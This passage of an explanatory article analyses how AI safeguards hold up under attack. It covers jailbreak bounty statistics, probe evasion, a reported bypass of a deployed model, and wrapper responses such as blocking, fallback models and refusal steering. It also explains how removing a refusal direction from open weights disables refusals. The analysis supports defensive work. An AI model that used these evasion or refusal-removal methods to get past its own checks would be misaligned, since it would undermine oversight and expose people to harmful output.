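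Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions, and half-complete answers were enough to pass. An attack that got complete answers to five questions would not count, so a system with no high-risk vulnerabilities could still have given some harmful answers.

The researchers used this protocol on four systems. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

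| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

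### What the counts support

The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate, but that rate comes from a single vulnerability. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, shows how uncertain it is. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The upper end of the interval is the value of λ at which at most one event would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives about 5.57. The lower end, about 0.025, is the value at which at least one event would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 198, the number of attempts in thousands, gives the range in the table. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand.

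All four intervals overlap, but systems with overlapping intervals can still differ measurably, so it is better to compare them directly. If the cascade with a probe were as vulnerable as the system with separate classifiers, it would be expected to have about three of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems together, and it would have one or none about 15% of the time. The same comparison between the two cascades gives about 50%. If their true rates matched those Anthropic observed, a study would need nearly eight million attempts on each cascade to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

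The evidence is somewhat better for judging the prompt and answer together, which all three newer systems do. Testers found eight vulnerabilities across the three systems in 993,000 attempts. If these systems were no better than the one with separate classifiers, a result this good would occur a little under 5% of the time. This is only suggestive, because nobody planned the comparison in advance and the systems differ in other ways.

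These calculations understate the uncertainty because the attempts aren't independent. Testers made the 198,000 attempts on the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. One unusually skilled tester could also change a count this small.

The rounds also differed in their questions and rewards. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. It raised the top reward but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice probably helped testers find vulnerabilities, while the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The two cascades are therefore the fairest pair to compare, although they protected different models.

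Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also point out that the vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the minimum time for any of the other three systems. But the minimum tends to fall as testers find more vulnerabilities, since each one is another chance to record a short time. The average time for the cascade without a probe was slightly longer, at 33 hours. These times are also the testers' own estimates.

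Four attacks on the system with separate classifiers succeeded on all eight questions, as did one on the exchange classifier. Testers in the reward programme found no such attack on either cascade. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The cascade with a probe received only about a third as many attempts in the programme, so the lack of a successful attack on all eight questions is weaker evidence of its robustness. The abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version bases its claim of protection against universal jailbreaks on the cascade without a probe, and presents the work on probes as exploratory.

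Anthropic's results give an operator some reason to use a probe as the first stage. The probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth, and testers found no sign that it made the system easier to defeat. But they made too few attempts to rule out a moderate loss of security. The upper end of the interval for the cascade with a probe is about three times the rate observed for the cascade without one.

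### Google's tests on disguised requests

Google's published results cover fixed sets of disguised cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues measured how often each classifier missed known jailbreaks and attacks that a language model had rewritten. The table shows these miss rates beside each classifier's errors on plain attacks and hard negatives.

| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed | Hard negatives flagged |
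|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Same probe design, highest token scores | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Simple mean probe | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |

The selected probe missed fewer attacks with a known jailbreak applied than without one. A likely explanation is that the jailbreaks themselves look suspicious, which helped the probe recognise requests it would otherwise have missed. If so, the 2.4% figure is weak evidence of how the probe would handle jailbreaks that look like ordinary text.

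Flash missed fewer of the rewritten requests, which read more naturally, than the selected probe did, but it also flagged twice as many hard negatives. The probe in the second row has the same design as the selected probe but uses the highest score in each head instead of averages over ten tokens. It missed nearly as few rewritten requests as Flash and flagged slightly fewer hard negatives. Much of the gap between the selected probe and Flash may therefore come from how readily each one flags a request rather than from a general weakness of activations.

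Google calls the set of rewritten requests "adaptive red teaming", but the language model rewrote each request only once, without feedback on whether the classifier had flagged it. Another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The researchers had first tried a method that used feedback over several rounds, but it did not do significantly better. A person working for days might do much better than either method. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research on why such a reduction may be impossible.

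### Do a probe and its model fail together?

According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, one reason probes might do worse than external classifiers under direct attack is that a probe takes its input from the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. A prompt that changes how the model processes a request could both weaken the model's trained refusals and lower the probe's score. An external classifier processes the text separately, so the attacker has to defeat it as well.

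Suppose 5% of an attacker's prompts get past the trained refusals and 5% get past the classifier. One prompt in 400 gets past both if the two failures are independent, but one in 20 does if the same prompts defeat both.

Anthropic later argued the opposite, that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its final output. To give a useful answer, the model has to work out what the user wants, which affects its activations. If an attacker disguised the request so well that neither the probe nor the model could detect it, the answer would be useless.

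Research has shown that attackers can evade probes. A linear probe's score depends on one direction among thousands in the model's activations, and a change at right angles to that direction leaves the score the same. The model could therefore keep the information it needs to answer while the probe's score stays low.

Defeating a model's refusals doesn't necessarily defeat the probe, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is still present in models whose refusals researchers have disabled. But that evidence comes from altered models, and a carefully written prompt might affect the activations differently.

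An external classifier is not fully independent of a probe. Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models and were trained on the same conversations as its probe. The probe tested on Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on scores from a text classifier built from Sonnet 4, so any systematic mistakes in those scores could have carried over to the probe, although training on ordinary labels worked about as well. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked jailbreak attempts differently, which is encouraging, but that comparison used a fixed set of attempts.

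No one yet knows whether a probe or an external classifier is more secure against direct attack. The most direct test would have people attack the same model twice, once with only a probe guarding it and once with only an external classifier. None of Anthropic's four rounds did this, and neither did the earlier comparison by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which reused attacks made against other safeguards.

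### Tests by outside researchers

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 1,500 combinations of common jailbreak techniques on leading models in June and July 2026. An experienced tester chose 500 of the combinations, and a program picked the other 1,000 at random. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

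| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random set | Universal jailbreaks, expert set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

These large differences show that some developers' safeguards are much stronger than others', but not which part of a safeguard is responsible. GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, although OpenAI released it before adding internal classifiers for GPT-5.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly even though Google runs probes in Gemini, but Google's published work on these probes covers only cyberattacks, and four of the five test areas concerned weapons. FAR.AI recommends using internal monitors together with independent text filters, but it tested each company's complete service and did not measure what either layer contributed.

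A result of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so at least 300,000 would work at that rate. In a check against human labels, the automated grader also missed about a quarter of the successful answers. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards.

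Computer Weekly reports that human testers at the UK's AI Security Institute could bypass every system they had tested, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. Neither report says whether the safeguards included internal classifiers.

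Researchers at Amazon bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that got slightly past them would reach only low-risk material, and it considered this bypass an example of such an attack.

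Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were very strong. By June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. But the 99% figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

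## How a wrapper issues a refusal

A classifier's score has no effect on the user until the wrapper acts on it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one, but how much this bothers a programmer depends on what the wrapper does next. Ending the conversation stops the programmer's work, while passing the request to a weaker model may barely disrupt it. Alibaba leaves this decision to the operator. An application that uses *PGuard* can report a flag, interrupt the answer or steer it, and can treat each category of harm differently.

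Most of these actions work with any classifier. Only activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes, requires access to the model's internals.

### Blocking the request

The wrapper waits for the prompt's score and, if it is above the threshold, blocks the request by sending the user a fixed message and none of the model's text. Developers who call Claude through its API get an empty answer with a category and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other general harms. Some refusals have no category, so a developer's program should check for the refusal itself rather than the category.

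According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. Only users who have raised some suspicion face this delay. If the checks pass, the answer starts streaming. Otherwise, the user sees a notice instead, which in one version of OpenAI's help page read "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a message about extra checks doesn't by itself mean the user has violated a policy.

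The operator also has to decide what happens if the classifier doesn't respond in time. In Khatri's library, the operator can set a time limit for a probe, such as a quarter of a second. If the probe exceeds it, the wrapper either lets the answer continue unchecked ("fail open") or stops it ("fail closed"). Khatri recommends failing closed when unchecked text would be worse than a cut-off answer. With that setting, a fault in the probe can take the whole chatbot offline.

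Blocks can extend beyond one request. OpenAI lets developers attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, and it blocks that identifier when it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies. It says it can't currently reverse such a block. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access for suspicious cybersecurity activity, which can apply to a developer's whole organisation if the developer hasn't supplied identifiers. One person's requests could then cut off every customer of a product. In the earlier example of a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate, only 8% of flags were right, so an operator who banned people after a single flag would mostly ban harmless users. OpenAI acts on repeated or high-confidence signals and in some cases sends warnings first.

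### Stopping an answer partway through

When a classifier flags an answer that the model is still writing, the wrapper tells the serving software to stop the model and stops sending text to the user. It has to do both because the model can produce more tokens after a stop request, and the fault in Anthropic's early deployment let users receive that text. The user sees an unfinished answer and usually a fixed message.

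The faster the classifier reacts, the less of the answer the user has received by then. Of the harmful answers PGuard detected in Alibaba's timing test on benchmark answers, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth.

If the wrapper scores a 500-token answer every ten tokens, it won't detect a score that passes the threshold at token 41 until token 50. At Alibaba's rates, the user would receive at most the first tenth of the answer (50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words) in 86% of the detected cases and at most 100 tokens in 92%. In the other 8%, the user would receive more than 100 tokens and perhaps nearly all of the answer. Harmful answers that PGuard misses would arrive in full.

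These figures are slightly optimistic for a wrapper that scores every tenth token, because Alibaba's timing test scored every token. A score that rises above the threshold for only a few tokens may fall again before the next check. An attacker who gets the model to begin with a long harmless introduction would also delay the flag, although the introduction does no damage.

The amount of harmful text the user receives matters more than the total amount of text. Suppose the first 30 tokens of a streamed answer are harmless, the score passes the threshold at token 42, and the wrapper detects this at token 50. The user has then received up to 20 harmful tokens. The operator can reduce that number by always holding back the most recent tokens. The table assumes that the model writes 50 tokens a second.

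| Text held back | Tokens received | Harmful tokens received | Wait before a harmless answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | None |
| Latest 10 tokens | 40 | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| Latest 20 tokens | 30 | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
| Whole answer | 0 | 0 | 10 seconds |

If the wrapper holds back ten tokens, it scores all text before the user receives it, but ten harmful tokens still get through because the classifier's score rose high enough only after several harmful words. The buffer has to cover that delay as well as the gap between checks. A buffer of 20 tokens is enough here and delays the start of the response by less than half a second, after which the text appears at the normal speed.

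Without a large enough buffer, the operator can only withdraw text that the user has already received. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer that ends in a classifier refusal, which in a chat window means deleting it from the screen. This can protect someone who might otherwise follow dangerous advice, but it does little against an attacker, whose program can save each token as it arrives.

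Developers also have to handle different signals from different suppliers. Anthropic uses the "refusal" stop reason, while OpenAI returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organisations that have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, this error can arrive partway through an answer.

### Passing the request to another model

A wrapper can also have a weaker model answer a flagged request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works in the company's apps. If a classifier flags a request to a Fable model, the wrapper reruns the request on a less capable Opus model. The user gets a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or the development of advanced AI models go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks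 attempts to extract the model's reasoning and provides no replacement answer.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same approach, in which classifiers sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests.

The weaker model, called the fallback model, has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If it answers, an attacker gains little, provided they could have chosen that model in the first place. A legitimate user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Because a false flag does less harm this way, the operator can set the classifier to flag more requests. Anthropic deliberately does this for Fable, redirecting a large share of the biology questions that could serve both research and weapons development. It advises professional biologists not to rely on these models for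 now.

However, one false flag can affect more than one answer. After a switch, the app stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, and the original message may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. The user may not have written the flagged text, because the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose another model.

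In the API, developers have to set up the fallback. They can let Anthropic choose the model or list up to three models for the server to try in order. If the flag comes before any text, the fallback model starts a new answer, and the user waits for both attempts. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. The user keeps what the stronger model wrote before the flag, and an operator who wants to prevent that needs a buffer, as when stopping an answer. If the answer isn't streamed, the server drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again.

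For about an hour after the switch, the server sends later requests in the conversation directly to the fallback model, so the developer doesn't pay for another attempt that the classifier would probably reject. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. A chatbot that starts other AI agents to do parts of its work needs a separate fallback for each of them, because the setting doesn't carry over.

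Anthropic also charges for some refusals to discourage attackers. A refusal that comes before any text is usually free, but Anthropic charges for it in the categories for biology, competing AI models and extraction of reasoning, where it has measured few false positives. Someone who tries thousands of variations on a biological weapons question therefore pays for each one.

### Discarding risky continuations

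A model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can sometimes lead to a safe answer and sometimes to a harmful one. A wrapper could sample several versions of the next passage from the model, discard those with the highest harm scores, and continue from one of the others. The user would see an ordinary answer, perhaps after a short delay.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* tests part of this idea. For each of 16 questions with a safe partial answer, Ling-3.0-flash wrote 24 different 64-token continuations. SingProbe scored the 384 resulting branches at their last token. Ling-3.0-flash then completed each branch eight times, and the guard model YuFeng-XGuard judged the 3,072 finished answers.

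About 76% of the answers were unsafe, and discarding branches at random made almost no difference. Discarding the half with the highest SingProbe scores reduced the unsafe share to 53%. Since the two halves average 76%, about 99% of the answers from the discarded half must have been unsafe, so choosing branches by their actual outcomes would have done no better. When 90% of the branches were discarded by SingProbe score, about 22% of the remaining answers were unsafe, while a perfect ranking would have left almost none. SingProbe was therefore very good at finding the worst branches but less good at ranking the rest.

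Sixteen starting points are too few to predict how this would work in a chatbot. Ant Group also chose only starting points where three to five of eight earlier continuations had been unsafe, which guaranteed a mixture of safe and harmful branches. For a prompt that nearly always leads to a harmful answer, the wrapper would have few safe branches to keep. The overall rate of 76% is surprisingly high, since three to five out of eight is only 38% to 63%. Ant Group doesn't explain the difference, which may come from requiring the 24 continuations to be distinct.

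After the wrapper had discarded half the branches, over half of the remaining answers were unsafe. The method would need another safeguard, such as a refusal if every branch scores high. Writing two versions of each passage and keeping the safer one also doubles the computation for that passage, though a wrapper could do this only when the score starts to rise. Ant Group didn't measure how the selection affects the quality of harmless answers.

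### Making the model write the refusal

Unlike the methods described so far, activation steering changes the model's calculations so that the model itself writes the refusal. The method goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

Like the direction in the Internal Compliance Score, this one runs between two averages. As *AlphaSteer* (2025) explains, researchers subtract the average activations for prompts that the model answers from the average for prompts that it refuses. To cause a refusal, the wrapper adds a multiple of the resulting vector, r, to the activations at chosen layers while the model is running:

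h′ = h + c · r

Suppose answered prompts average 1 along this direction and refused prompts average 6. Adding the vector r with a multiplier of c = 1 moves a typical harmless question from 1 to 6, where the model usually refuses. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the vector made models refuse harmless instructions. They also removed the direction from the activations at every layer and token, which made models comply with harmful instructions they had almost always refused.

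*PatchBench* (2026) includes adding the vector to every conversation as a comparison, and reports that this can produce high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens answers to harmless ones. Choosing a more specific direction doesn't solve the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear. Steering along any of them gave much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

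The remedy is to steer only when a classifier detects harm. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the prompt's activations with a condition vector. If the two match closely enough, the system causes a refusal by adding a behaviour vector to the model's activations each time it computes a token of its answer. The condition vector works like a very simple probe, and the steering is the wrapper's response to the probe's score.

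This design checks the condition only once, before the answer begins, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. Steering can also fail after a correct detection. Lee and colleagues warn that an imperfect behaviour vector may not produce a refusal every time and that the results depend heavily on the settings. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering had the strongest effect in Llama models and a much smaller one in Gemma models. One vector made the model say that it didn't know the answer, and another made it say that the request was unsafe, so a steered refusal may sound natural while giving the wrong reason.

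Newer methods are designed to affect harmless conversations less. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to act, AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to the request, and AlphaSteer calculates a different change for each input. AlphaSteer constrains this change to be close to zero for activations typical of harmless prompts. This should protect ordinary requests, but a legitimate question about malware may produce activations closer to those of an attack. The method in *ALTSTEER* steers the model first towards a refusal and then towards a constructive alternative.

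### How much selective steering helps

Ant Group has measured the benefit of intervening selectively, although its method changes the model's choice of tokens instead of its activations. It trained an altered copy of a medical model, AntAngelMed, to make errors such as recommending the wrong dose. When probes detect a risk, the system compares the two versions' scores for the original model's most likely next tokens:

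new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × error-prone score

Suppose the original model scores a 500 mg dose at 2.0 and a 50 mg dose at 1.8, while the error-prone copy scores them at 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 2, the new scores are 0 and 3.4, so the system is now much more likely to output 50 mg.

The table compares results when the correction runs never, always, or only when the probes trigger it.

| Correction | AIME (mathematics) | Arena-Hard (general requests) | HealthBench (medicine) |
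|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.7 | 52.1 | 88.8 |
| Always | 60.0 | 46.2 | 88.4 |
| When the probes trigger it | 66.7 | 52.1 | 90.1 |

Running the correction all the time lowered scores on five of Ant Group's six general tests. The drop in mathematics was only four problems out of 60, but the drop on general requests is more convincing. When the probes controlled the correction, they triggered it in 4.7% of the HealthBench examples and never in the other tests, so the other scores didn't change. Constant correction also raised the average time per answer from 37 to 61 seconds, while a single correction lasting 64 tokens would raise it to about 39.

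On a separate set of medical questions, the selective system removed the error from 25% of the wrong answers, making half of these safe and the other half uncertain. It also turned 1.8% of the safe answers into wrong or uncertain ones. This rate was 6.8% among the safe answers it tried to correct, which implies that it tried to correct about 27% of all safe answers. The probes classified mathematics and general requests as outside their scope, but they were much less precise within medicine, as earlier probes were with legitimate questions about malware. A wrapper that steered towards refusal with similar precision would refuse to answer many patients' questions.

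Steering also relies on the protected model to produce the refusal. A steered model may still answer a flagged request, so the operator would need to check its output again. If the wrapper instead withholds all of the model's text and returns a fixed message, the refusal is certain once the classifier has flagged the request.

### What training can add

A wrapper can still refuse a request when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing, if a probe detects the harm in the model's activations. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but the harmfulness signal remained in its activations. A probe trained on that signal could catch such requests.

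The operator can also change a wrapper without retraining the chatbot. Raising a threshold takes effect immediately, and different products can have different rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5 does not. An operator could also relax the cyber classifier for a verified security company and leave it unchanged for everyone else.

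Developers can instead try to build stronger protection into the model. In 2024, Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights so that activations associated with harmful output become unusable to the model, while activations on harmless text stay almost the same. Unlike ordinary refusal training, this method doesn't depend on the model recognising a harmful request and declining it. However, a model that starts to write harmful instructions may produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

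Cunningham, Peng and colleagues mention building the protection into the model itself as an alternative to their internal classifiers. They warn that this could affect the model's performance on other tasks, make weaknesses harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. Their retrained last layer avoids these problems.

Unlike a circuit breaker or a fixed message, a model trained to refuse can explain which part of a request is the problem and help with the rest. If someone who has had an accident with cleaners asks how to make a toxic gas, the model can decline to give the recipe and explain how to air out the room. A wrapper's message usually gives only a general reason.

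OpenAI has extended this idea in its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strict choice between complying and refusing doesn't suit biology and cybersecurity well, because a general answer may be safe when detailed instructions are not. Safe-completion training evaluates the answer itself, so a model can give a limited answer instead of refusing. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than the older o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. The two models differ in other ways too, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. The training also doesn't protect against a jailbreak that makes the model ignore it.

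Refusals by the model and by the wrapper work well in sequence. The model can handle most borderline requests with a partial answer and an explanation, and the wrapper stops the more serious cases in which the model complies anyway. This requires the operator to let the model answer before deciding whether to block the response.

### Models that other people run

A wrapper protects only the service that includes it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in their own software and decide which classifiers to use and what to do with the scores. SingProbe, for example, is a separate add-on, so a person who downloads a model it supports can leave the probe out. The developer can't add the missing check, install an improved classifier on someone else's computer, or block a user who never connects to the developer's servers.

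Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, and so are circuit breakers if the developer merges them into the published model. They work in any software that runs the model, so they are harder to avoid than a separate probe. But someone who has the weights can change them. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals without retraining, using a method that needs access to the activations, which everyone running an open model has. Further training can also weaken built-in protections.

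Developers who want to release weights therefore have to assume that some users will run the model without any refusals, and judge whether its capabilities are safe enough when used that way. A company that hosts the same model can still guard its own service with a probe and a wrapper, and can keep users from reaching the weights or changing the software. This protects its customers and makes the service harder to misuse, but attackers can download their own copy of the model.
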